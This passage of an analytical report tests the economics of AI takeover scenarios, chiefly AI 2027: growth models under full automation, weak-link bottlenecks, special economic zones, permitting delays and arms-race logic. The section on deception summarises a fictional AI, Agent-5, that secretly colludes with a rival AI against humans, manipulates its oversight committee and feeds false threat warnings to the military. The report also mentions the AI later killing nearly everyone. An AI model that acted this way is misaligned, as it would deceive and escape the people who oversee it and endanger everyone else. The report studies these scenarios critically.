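Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start their review with the simplest case, in which machines and people can replace each other completely:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, the workers' contribution to output becomes negligible and output grows in proportion to the number of machines, as in the AK model. The growth rate is then sA − d, where s is the share of output that owners reinvest and d is the share of machines that wears out each year.

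Such an economy doesn't have to grow fast. Suppose machines produce output worth half their own value each year, as in US manufacturing, and 8% of them wear out. If the owners reinvest everything, capital grows by 42% a year. If they reinvest a fifth, roughly what rich countries invest now, it grows by 2% (this report's calculations, which ignore the cost of robots). Binder's input-output result is a much more detailed estimate of the same growth rate. Because growth depends on the share reinvested, an ending has to explain who reinvests the output and why. Trammell and Korinek note that higher returns could raise or lower saving, and that income would shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income.

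Automating production lets machines build more machines, so K can grow without more workers, while automating research improves the technology, which raises A and B. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research alone might not be enough, because its effect depends on whether a huge number of AI researchers can usefully work in parallel or run into limits like those on Amodei's list. When both are automated, each machine also builds more machines than the last one did. In their illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

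In *AI 2027*, AI automates research in 2027 and production from 2028. Evidence that AI is automating research, such as AI writing most of a laboratory's code, doesn't show that automated production will follow within a year.

Natural resources could slow this growth without stopping it. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year and land's share is 5%, the economy grows by 20% a year. In today's economy, where labour is also in limited supply, the same progress would give growth of about 1.5% a year (this report's calculation). The fixed-land result assumes that other inputs can partly replace land. An essential resource with no replacement would eventually stop growth.

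Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't require cheap AI. If a machine could do every job at some price, rising wages would eventually make it worth buying. But the argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and endings set in 2028 or 2030 depend on the timing.

### When people still do a tenth of it

The case against rapid growth starts from weak links, the tasks that machines can't do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats the economist Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 when a rubber seal failed. The quality of the shuttle's other parts couldn't make up for the failed seal.

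How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. If the price of one rises by 1% relative to the other, buyers use σ% less of it relative to the other. If σ is zero, they use the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is above one, total output can grow without limit even if only one of the two does.

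Suppose that an economy spends 90% of its money on tasks that AI can do and 10% on tasks that only people can do. Let X be the output of the automated tasks and H the output of the human ones, both equal to 1 at the start. If σ is 0.5, total output Y is given by

1/Y = 0.9/X + 0.1/H

If X becomes infinite while H stays at 1, the first term disappears and Y is 10. Unlimited output from nine-tenths of the economy raises the total only tenfold. If AI then learns to do the last tenth, H grows along with X, and total output equals X and is no longer capped.

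The table shows what happens on the way to the ceiling if automated output doubles every year (all figures are this report's calculations).

| Year | Automated output | Total output | Growth that year | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 53% | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 22% | 78% |
| 7 | 128 | 9.3 | 7% | 93% |
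| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 1% | 99% |

In this example, the economy booms despite its weak links. For three years it grows faster than any large economy ever has, and an observer could easily mistake this for the start of a growth explosion. By the tenth year, growth has fallen below today's rate.

In the last column, AI does the same tasks throughout, but they become so cheap that their share of spending falls from 90% to 1%. People often underestimate how much AI has automated because a small share of GDP can mean either that AI does little or that it does a lot very cheaply.

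Falling prices eventually reduce the robot owners' revenue too. It rises from 0.9 times the economy's starting output to about 2.5 times in the third year, then falls to 0.6 times by the seventh, even though the robots produce 16 times as much as in the third. Private investors would stop expanding the factories well before the seventh year. Growth would continue only if someone wanted the factories for a reason other than profit, such as an arms race, or if an AI with its own goals controlled the investment.

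The tenfold ceiling assumes that the number of people doing the human tasks stays the same. If workers were spread evenly over all tasks at first and then all moved into the last tenth, H would also rise tenfold and the ceiling would be a hundredfold. Binder's reply to the weak-links argument relies on this effect, which lets the economy double between six and seven times before growth stops.

The ceiling is even more sensitive to σ. The next table uses the formula (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the share of spending on automated tasks, and again keeps H fixed. The multiples are this report's calculations.

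| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of spending | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour, a third of spending | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of spending | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% of spending | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| Everything | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

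The formula and the shares in the first two rows come from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which uses the second row to represent AI that can do all cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, and cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. Both figures are for economies in which people still did much of the work, so they may be a poor guide to one where machines are a thousand times as plentiful and engineers have redesigned every process to avoid using people.

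### How long the weak links could last

Jones and Tonetti study how automation has worked since 1950 to estimate when machines might take over the remaining tasks. In their model, a company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first, and the gain comes later because machines keep improving faster than people. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If American companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

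The model then projects automation forward, with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so that date only marks where the model breaks down, but growth before then would be explosive.

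The paper's figures have changed between versions, and the ones given here come from the March 2026 draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case, by then labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects at least 30% by that date, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

Nobody has official records of which tasks companies automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in American business, which the projections depend on, falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

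Long-run growth is also very sensitive to the strength of the feedback loop. Let Φ be the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1% and funds more research. If the population grows at rate n, long-run growth is Φn/(1 − Φ). For the typical-business case, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives 19% a year, though the economy takes far longer than a century to reach that rate. Growth would be 9% with Φ at 0.90 and 49% with Φ at 0.98, and it would explode with Φ at 1 or above (this report calculated these alternatives). No one can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these cases applies.

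The model also shows why current GDP figures can't settle the argument. Jones and Tonetti run three versions of the typical-business case: one in which all tasks are eventually automated, one in which 3% never are, and one in between. The three paths look the same for 75 years and then diverge widely.

Recent growth is evidence against the computer-industry case as a description of the economy so far. That simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year and reaches 6.1% by 2030, so growth should be about 5% now (this report's interpolation). Economists at three large American banks expect US growth of 2.6% for 2026 and 1.9–2.5% for 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). They expect growth to slow because AI investment is no longer growing at its fastest rate. But an ending in which robots replace workers from 2028 doesn't imply unusual GDP growth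 in 2026.

Jones doesn't rule out a growth explosion. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he considers machines that can do everything a person can, and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth would speed up. But large gains would come only after machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously people take these bottlenecks. The two sides agree on the mathematics. Once machines can do every task, Jones and Tonetti's production formula makes output depend on capital alone, as in Trammell and Korinek's simplest case.

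### What the main estimates assume

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He estimated that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. Other summaries give his GDP figure of 0.10–0.16 points a year, which includes the extra investment that AI would prompt. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data and got 0.7 points a year for productivity. Both estimates cover only software that helps with a limited set of tasks, so they can't be evidence against a robot economy.

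RAND, an American research organisation, has published a simulation that does let AI replace every worker. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI workers can do any job and companies can copy them. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, the economy grows by an average of 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World.

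Growth of 5.8% seems low for an economy that no longer needs people. One reason it isn't higher is that AI workers still need ordinary buildings and machinery, and Agent World invests only 20–30% of its output. Another is that the number of AI workers depends on spending on computing and on how much computing each worker needs. Nobody knows how much each needs, so Sytsma varies the amount by a factor of a thousand. Some simulations end with fewer than a tenth as many AI workers as people, and others with thousands of times as many. The 3.8 points are the average across all the simulations. The median is 2.6 points, and some simulations exceed 10.

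Sytsma's averages are easy to mix up when quoting them. Sytsma's report puts Agent World's economy at about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's in 2045. Twenty years of growth at 5.8% instead of 2.0% would make it only 2.1 times as large, and growth at the median rate of 4.6% would make it about 1.7 times as large (this report's calculations). The average size is higher because a few simulations with enormous growth pull it up. These extreme cases are more relevant than the average to a scenario with millions of superintelligences, although the simulation probably overstates their growth because it doesn't model energy limits explicitly.

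In their review for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu called explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence was unwarranted. Epoch AI's later GATE model estimates when full automation would happen. It converts investment in chips into computing power, computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share into output, part of which buys more chips. The estimated date depends on a guess about how much computing power each additional task requires.

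Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) get the fastest result of the recent models. With full automation of software and 5% automation elsewhere, their model reaches a singularity, or growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks matter only if automation is slow. This can be consistent with Jones and Tonetti's results, because the two papers assume very different speeds of automation. Jones and Tonetti project the pace of past automation forward, while the six-year result starts with software already fully automated. The six-year figure isn't a forecast for factories, because technology in a model can improve continuously, while construction involves delays such as waiting for concrete to cure.

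Most forecasters expect much less growth than any of these models would allow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. In every group, the median respondent expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. According to the paper, standard forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, so the median forecast is 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points higher, a difference several times Acemoglu's figure.

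The survey also asked about a world in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the results: growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and about 10 million fewer jobs. In the worked example, growth would eventually end up almost where it started if AI surpassed people at 90% of tasks, but not if AI could do them all. Because the survey asked about "many" tasks, it provides little evidence about what respondents expect if AI can do all of them.

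Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Epoch AI review, shows that someone can expect explosive growth without expecting it soon. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

| What AI does | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cuts costs for about 5% of tasks (Acemoglu) | Under 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth |
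| Advances substantially by 2030 (survey median) | 2.5% growth a year |
| Surpasses people at many tasks by 2030 (survey) | 3.5% growth a year by 2050 |
| Continues automation at its historical pace | 2.5% growth a year by 2075 |
| Makes all machines improve like computers | 9.6% growth a year by 2040 |
| Replaces any worker, within limits on computing (Agent World) | 5.8% growth a year on average to 2045 |
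| Broadly replaces human labour (Epoch AI review) | 30% growth a year or more is plausible |

### Placing an ending in the debate

To compare an ending with these estimates, a reader can ask what share of tasks it automates, by what date, and who wants the extra output. The share should be weighted by spending, because one expensive task can matter more than many cheap ones.

The race ending of *AI 2027* requires full automation by mid-2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone and its factories can no longer depend on people for any task. In 2028, people still do much of the physical work in the zones, which leaves about two years from the opening of the zones to full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, the last weak links disappear around 2060. Most of the thirty-year gap comes from the scenario's assumption that superintelligence would design robots far faster than human engineers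 improved computers, and economists have no past data on that.

Demand is less of a problem in this ending. Governments first want weapons, and later the AI wants more factories, so no one has to find customers when prices collapse.

The slowdown ending still has people in it, and they may want some things only from other people. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's suggestions of childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Such jobs could limit GDP growth in the same way as the human tenth in the example. They would not limit the robot economy, which hardly uses them, so a checker should ask whether a factory could keep running without each remaining human task. Laws that require a person to approve a design or drive a truck also create weak links, though a government can repeal them.

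*AI 2040* gives enough figures for a numerical test. Its employment rate falls from 62% to 8%, so about 13% of today's work remains. Labour receives roughly two-thirds of GDP, so the remaining work accounts for about 8.6% of spending. If machines couldn't do that work and σ were 0.5, output could rise at most 12-fold, but the scenario's footnote has it growing 200-fold. Reaching 200-fold would require σ to be at least 0.68. These are this report's calculations, and they apply the American figures to the whole world. Machines might also be able to do most of the remaining jobs, with people keeping those jobs because they or their customers prefer it. In that case, the growth figure holds only if nothing essential depends on those jobs.

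A writer can use the same method in reverse. If an ending needs seven doublings and σ is 0.5, the tasks that only people can do must account for less than 1/128 (about 0.8%) of spending. If everyone can move into those tasks, the limit rises to about 9% (this report's calculations). An ending with two or three doublings can leave many more tasks to people.

### Growth that GDP may not show

A robot economy that mostly builds more of itself could also grow much faster than its output of consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where machines build machines without any labour, but consumer goods still need workers. If capital's share in consumer production is a third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so when the number of machines doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years. If machines are an even poorer substitute for workers in consumer industries,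 consumption might barely grow. Trammell and Korinek treat the first version as a special case and set it aside, but it resembles the zones in *AI 2027*, where most new capacity goes into building more capacity.

GDP should count new factories, since it includes investment as well as consumption, but falling prices can hide much of their growth. This is because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machines from the zones make up 2% of GDP, and their number doubles every year while their price halves. If everything else grows by 2% a year, measured GDP grows by about 3.5%. After ten years, the zones make 1,024 times as many machines, but GDP is only 41% larger, compared with 22% if machine output had also grown by 2% a year (this report's calculations). Computers have followed this pattern. Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many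 transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

Statisticians would also have trouble valuing factories that the robot economy builds for its own use. When a company builds something for itself, there is no sale to record, so statisticians usually estimate its value from what it cost to make. A zone that mines its own ore and pays no wages would have few recorded costs, so much of its growth could be missing from GDP until it sold something to the outside economy or weapons to a government.

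## Checking what a special economic zone could and could not speed up

Governments waive red tape in both endings of *AI 2027*, but this saves a project only the time it would have spent waiting for permission. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim more than that. Right after the zones appear in the slowdown ending, they write that "the bottleneck is physical". To estimate how much time a waiver would save, a reader can split a project's duration into legal waiting, equipment delivery, construction, and learning to run the finished plant.

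### Durations of four kinds of project

*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) gives the average length of each stage of developing a mine, based on 34 copper mines that opened from 2002 on. The US mining association supported the study. The American Public Power Association summarises figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on how long new power plants take to connect to the US grid. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) measures construction times for 635 chip plants. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range for data centres that use a gigawatt or more.

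| Project | Legal waiting | What a waiver would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | About 4 years for a US environmental review, and part of the 1.4 years before construction | Most of 12.4 years of exploration and studies, then 2.4 years of construction |
| Grid connection for a US power plant | Well over 3 years from request to agreement | About 2 years from agreement to operation |
| US chip plant | 12–18 months for air permits on some large projects; 4.5 years for a full federal review, if it needs one | 2.5 years from the start of construction to production |
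| Gigawatt data centre | Depends on the site | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |

The 4.5 years is an average for 1,276 federal reviews of all kinds of projects. A chip plant would need such a review only if its federal subsidies counted as a "major federal action". The two years for the grid is rough because it is the difference between two medians from different groups of projects.

Stages can also overlap. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey in which large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive. If a developer orders one on the day it applies for a three-year permit, waiving the permit saves only about six months, because the transformer still takes about two and a half years (this report's calculation). Treating the stages as sequential would overstate the saving.

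### A copper mine without permits

The average copper mine takes 16.2 years from discovery to production. Bonakdarpour and colleagues don't separate permits from the rest of the first 12.4 years, so suppose those years include a full four-year US environmental review. Suppose also that the 1.4 years before construction are all legal waiting, although companies spend some of that time raising money. Together these delays take 5.4 years, a third of the total, and a zone that removed them would leave 10.8 years (this report's calculation). VerWey quotes a 2021 White House review that gave a similar figure of at least ten years for a critical-minerals project, not counting permits.

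Of the 10.8 years, 8.4 go to finding, drilling, testing and planning, and 2.4 to building. AI could probably shorten the first part a lot. Geologists drill some holes, wait for the lab results and then decide where to drill next. Robots could run many drills at once, and an AI could choose better places to drill. Construction is harder to speed up when the ore is deep, because only a limited number of robots can fit at the bottom of a shaft to dig.

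Suppose AI explores and plans in a tenth of the usual time and builds in a fifth, as *AI 2027* assumes for converting factories. The mine would then open after 16 months with the waiver and after 6.7 years without it. Without the waiver, legal waiting would rise from a third of the total time to four-fifths (this report's calculations). The faster AI makes everything else, the larger the share of the total time a zone would save, so Kokotajlo and colleagues are right that their buildout needs one.

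A zone could save more time by using deposits that somebody has already explored. In the race ending, the zones open in mid-2028. If work on such a mine began then and took the average time, the mine would produce its first copper around the end of 2030, by which time the AI has killed nearly everyone. If the work went five times as fast, the mine would open within six months.

Some headline figures for mines exaggerate how long permits delay them. In *From Discovery to Delay*, Manalo (2026) puts the average time from discovery to opening at nearly 30 years for mines that are not yet operating, five times the figure for the 1990s, and mostly blames permits. But the study covers only mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened before 2000 must have taken less than ten years, and part of the increase comes from this choice of sample. Difficulty raising money also causes long delays. The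 Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia, for example, finished its feasibility study in 2011 but had trouble securing funds and opened only in 2018 (Manalo, 2024).

### Chip plants, power lines and data centres

According to VerWey's figures, a new chip plant in the 2010s took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. The gap of eight or nine months is a rough guide to how much time friendlier officials and more experienced builders could together save once construction has begun. Even in Japan, which had the shortest average of any region over the full thirty years, a plant took 584 days.

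Much of the remaining time comes after the building is up. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC finished the shell of its second Arizona plant in 2025 and planned to start installing tools in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that the company expects mass production in the second half of 2027, about two years after it finished the shell. TSMC had already moved that date up from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

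Qualifying the production lines can take up to a year once the tools are in, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, and advanced chips go through more than 1,000 steps. Better planning could reduce failed batches. But if a chip takes three months to make, as geohot says, engineers can complete only four consecutive batches a year. Testing many variations at once would help more than thinking faster between batches.

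The grid queue is mostly engineering work. Grid operators must study whether a new power plant would overload the lines, and the American Public Power Association says many already use AI software to speed up those studies. A superintelligence might finish them in days, with or without a waiver. The zone would still have to wait for transformers. It could avoid the grid by building its own power station, but large gas turbines also have long waiting lists. Chevron ordered seven about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

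Data-centre builders already look for places that resemble a special economic zone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions plans for gigawatt sites in states with plenty of natural gas and less red tape, such as Texas. The fastest projects in Epoch AI's range take just over a year, which is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast data centres can be built under light regulation with today's methods.

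### What real zones have changed

Most special economic zones offer lower taxes, duty-free imports, prepared land or looser labour rules. Shenzhen, which China opened in 1980 next to Hong Kong, offered all of these. Foreign companies paid 15% tax on profits, could hire workers on contracts instead of for life, and could later buy the right to use land at auction. According to official figures, the city's economy grew 20.7% a year from 1980 to 2019, doubling every 3.7 years. A 2010 World Bank study by Zeng gives 58% a year for 1980–84, or a doubling every 18 months (this report's conversions). Shenzhen is one of the most successful zones and started from almost nothing, and even its fastest growth was slower than the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*.

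Shenzhen is also famous for the speed of its builders, who at their peak added a storey to the International Trade Centre every three days. At that rate, the tower's 50 or so storeys would have taken five months, but the project took about three years. Scenario writers can easily underestimate how long a project will take by applying the speed of its fastest step to the whole job.

The other zones that China opened at the same time grew more slowly than Shenzhen. By Zeng's figures, Zhuhai grew by 32% a year in 1980–84, Xiamen by 13% and Shantou by 9%, which was slightly below the national rate. The zones had similar privileges, so Shenzhen's lead probably owes a lot to neighbouring Hong Kong, which supplied capital, managers, orders and a working port. Millions of workers also came from the rest of China.

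Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) compared 346 zones in 22 emerging economies, using night-time light to estimate economic activity. They found that growth was hard to sustain after the early years, and that large zones and those near big cities tended to do better. More generous tax breaks seemed to make little difference. The study measures activity inside zones, so it can't show whether a waiver made a particular factory open sooner.

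Many zones have barely operated. India's national auditor found in 2014 that only 152 of the country's 392 formally designated zones were operating. Even when a zone has special rules on paper, investors can still have to wait for officials. Senegal opened a free zone in Dakar in 1974 and closed it to new firms 25 years later, after slow approvals and high costs had kept most companies away.

VerWey describes a more practical kind of zone in Singapore. Four industrial estates offer chipmakers plots with roads and power already in place, and some ready-made buildings with chilled water and bulk gas. The estates have attracted 14 firms with 18,600 workers. But Southeast Asia as a whole had the longest average construction time for chip plants, 781 days, so the evidence that the estates attract companies is stronger than the evidence that they speed up construction.

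The zones in *AI 2027* would differ from all of these. The story puts a central planner into a market economy, the reverse of what happened in Shenzhen, which let markets into a planned one. Real zones mostly sell to customers elsewhere and import machines that others already know how to make, but the fictional ones build mostly for themselves, using designs that no supplier has made before. An AI planner could coordinate a thousand building sites better than any zone authority has.

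### The nearest policies in 2026

No government has a zone like those in the story. The closest American measure is a July 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites that month. An executive order can't waive state permits or Acts of Congress.

Britain announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, starting with Culham in Oxfordshire. The zones offer help with planning and grid connections, but ordinary planning law still applies. The proposal for special compute zones in the United States is more ambitious. The Institute for Progress argues that the country will probably need 5-gigawatt clusters within five years to stay at the forefront of AI.

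Zones for robots have mostly been places to test them. In 2003, Japan opened one in Fukuoka where developers could test robots on public streets. Since 2022, Shenzhen has used its special lawmaking powers to let driverless cars onto some roads. In 2020, South Korea created a zone in Daegu where mobile factory robots could work while moving, which its safety rules had not allowed. China's robotics districts, such as Beijing's E-Town, mainly offer subsidies, premises and test sites.

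| Policy | What it eases | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| US order on data centres | Federal reviews and access to federal land | Four sites chosen in 2025, with a target of operating by the end of 2027 |
| UK AI Growth Zones | Planning delays and grid access | Named sites, each expected to have at least 500 megawatts by 2030 |
| Special compute zones | Federal obstacles to 5-gigawatt clusters | A proposal |
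| Shenzhen's driverless-car rules | The need for a human driver on some roads | Driverless cars on those roads |
| Robot zones in Japan and South Korea | Particular road and factory rules | Test areas |

The American and British target dates are still ahead, so it is too early to tell from either programme how much time a zone saves. Some states are withdrawing the tax breaks that zones usually offer. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, at least 25 states considered bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax subsidies for data centres. Eight passed them, and Maine abolished its subsidies.

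### What lies outside the fence

A waiver applies only where the government that grants it has authority. VerWey reports that Intel has more than 16,000 suppliers, and that its tungsten comes from smelters and refiners in eight countries. One machine for printing the most advanced chips arrives in 40 freight containers. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's chip plant in Austin shut down for weeks and the company lost over $270 million, although nothing was wrong with the plant's permits or equipment.

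Even at home, one government's approval may not be enough. The Resolution copper project in Arizona cleared its main federal hurdle in March 2026, but Manalo notes that it still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste. Manalo (2025) reports in *From 6 years to 18 years* that a provincial ban on open-pit mining in the Philippines lasted 12 years and held up the Tampakan copper and gold project. A checker can list the zone's mines, ports, power lines and foreign suppliers, and ask who could waive the rules for each.

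Some safety rules prevent losses of output, so counting every rule as pure delay is another common mistake. In January 2019 a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam's owner, Vale, then had to halt other mines, and its iron ore output fell by about a fifth that year. A zone that skipped the checks on such dams would open its mines sooner, but its planners should subtract the output they expect to lose to accidents. Superintelligent engineers might have fewer accidents, though they would also be building new designs at record speed.

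Regulators can make some rules faster to comply with without weakening them. VerWey describes an air permit that let Intel make 150–200 changes at an Oregon plant without seeking approval for each one, as long as total emissions stayed below an agreed limit. This saved the company "hundreds of business days". A zone that limited pollution and measured it continuously could get much of the speed of a waiver while keeping the protection.

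### Whether people would give permission

Voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They passed five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, along with milder restrictions. They also rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Six local votes earlier in the year also favoured limits. One was probably in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, where early results in June pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*).

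The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre already planned there (Greenwood, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 2026). The mayor, who opposed the measure, also objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres. The measure's supporters told the Minot Daily News that a campaign against it was a major reason it failed (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

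These votes are not a random sample of the country, because measures reach the ballot where people already care about the issue. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding (counted for this report). A national poll in September 2025 was less lopsided, with 44% of Americans saying they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025). Construction also continues. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment as threats even to projects that big technology companies back. So far, a developer that one town turns away can often go to another.

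In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most voters want AI to stop and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, but national governments open the zones anyway. A government can do this by using federal land, which is largely exempt from local zoning, or by passing a law that overrides local objections. The local votes are stronger evidence against the later part of the race ending, where the AI uses trillions of dollars and its "total capture of government and media" to get permission to build where people live.

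Money might change some minds, because people in the story receive a luxurious basic income, whereas the voters of 2026 were mostly judging projects that would bring them little income and add noise, traffic or higher electricity bills. If Harwood's campaigners are right about why they lost, persuasion can work too, though a town with 430 voters is a small test. But the people who profit may not be the ones who live next to the factories, and early investors becoming trillionaires would not by itself help the neighbours.

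Permission also has to last. Ecuador granted the Loma Larga gold mine an environmental licence in June 2025, but revoked it four months later after it set off protests by Indigenous groups and farmers worried about their water. A zone that doubles its area every year would face this risk on a growing scale, since each year it would need permission for as much new land as it already covered.

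## Judging whether military rivalry would make governments allow it

A government that believed a rival was about to overpower it might override local votes and keep a zone open despite protests. Both endings of AI 2027 use this belief to explain why the United States and China create their zones. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Industrial output decides military power.
2. A robot economy multiplies industrial output.
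3. A rival will build one.
4. A government must therefore waive its own rules or lose to the rival.

The conclusion also assumes that rules are what slows the country down. A country short of transformers or smelters could waive every rule and still fall behind.

### Whether the zones need the deception

In the race ending, Agent-5 warns the US military about Chinese drones, hypersonic missiles, interceptors and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. By then, it and the Chinese AI have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. Both governments respond by arming, so the warnings soon come true anyway. By 2029 both have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry.

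Governments would probably have created the zones even without the deception. In the slowdown ending, the President asks for advice from Safer-3, an AI that is not working against him. It offers three strategies: hold back and let China get ahead, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race, and both countries announce their zones.

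American leaders also turn down a deal in the race ending. In November 2027 of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, months before the warnings about China's weapons, China offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. This refusal is weaker evidence because Agent-5 is already manipulating the committee that oversees it.

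A writer could therefore remove the lie and keep the zones, but would need leaders who prefer racing to a deal they could get. The story also gives little support to the premise that a rival will build a robot economy whatever happens, because in both endings China wants a mutual slowdown before either country has a zone.

### Starting size and head starts

Suppose a country has 25% of world output. If its whole economy doubles every year while the rest of the world grows by 3%, it will have 83% after four years. But a robot economy would start as a small part of the country's industry. If it began at 1% of national output and doubled yearly, it would need about 6.6 years to match the rest of the country's economy, even if the rest didn't grow.

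The table shows how much the starting size matters when everything outside the robot economy grows by 3% a year (all figures are this report's calculations).

| Robot economy's starting share of national output | Country's share of world output after four years | Years until it has half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 44% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 27% | 8.0 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 11.5 |

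The 1% row is closest to *AI 2027*. At $30,000 each, a million robots a month would be worth $360 billion a year, a little over 1% of US output. On these figures, a rival would have years to respond before the zones changed the balance of the world economy.

The military balance could change sooner. The United States spends about 3% of its output on defence, and only a fraction of that on new weapons. If a robot economy worth 1% of US output made only weapons, it could more than double the country's weapons purchases, but it wouldn't grow.

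Suppose two zones start at the same size, and each would double its output yearly if it reinvested everything. One puts a fifth of its output into weapons, while the other builds only factories. After four years, the first produces about nine times as much as at the start and the second 16 times. If the second then switched entirely to weapons, it could match the first's arsenal in about ten weeks, but until the switch it would have no new weapons (this report's calculations). In *AI 2027*, most capacity is used to build more capacity, which makes sense only if neither side expects a war soon.

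A short head start gives little advantage unless growth is extremely fast. In the race ending, China's AI is three months behind. If two equal zones doubled in size every year and one opened three months earlier, the older zone would stay 19% larger. If they doubled every week, it would stay about 8,000 times as large (this report's calculations). These figures leave out any advantage the leader might have from better designs. But the claim that a government can't spare a few months for negotiations mostly depends on doubling times much shorter than a year.

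### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

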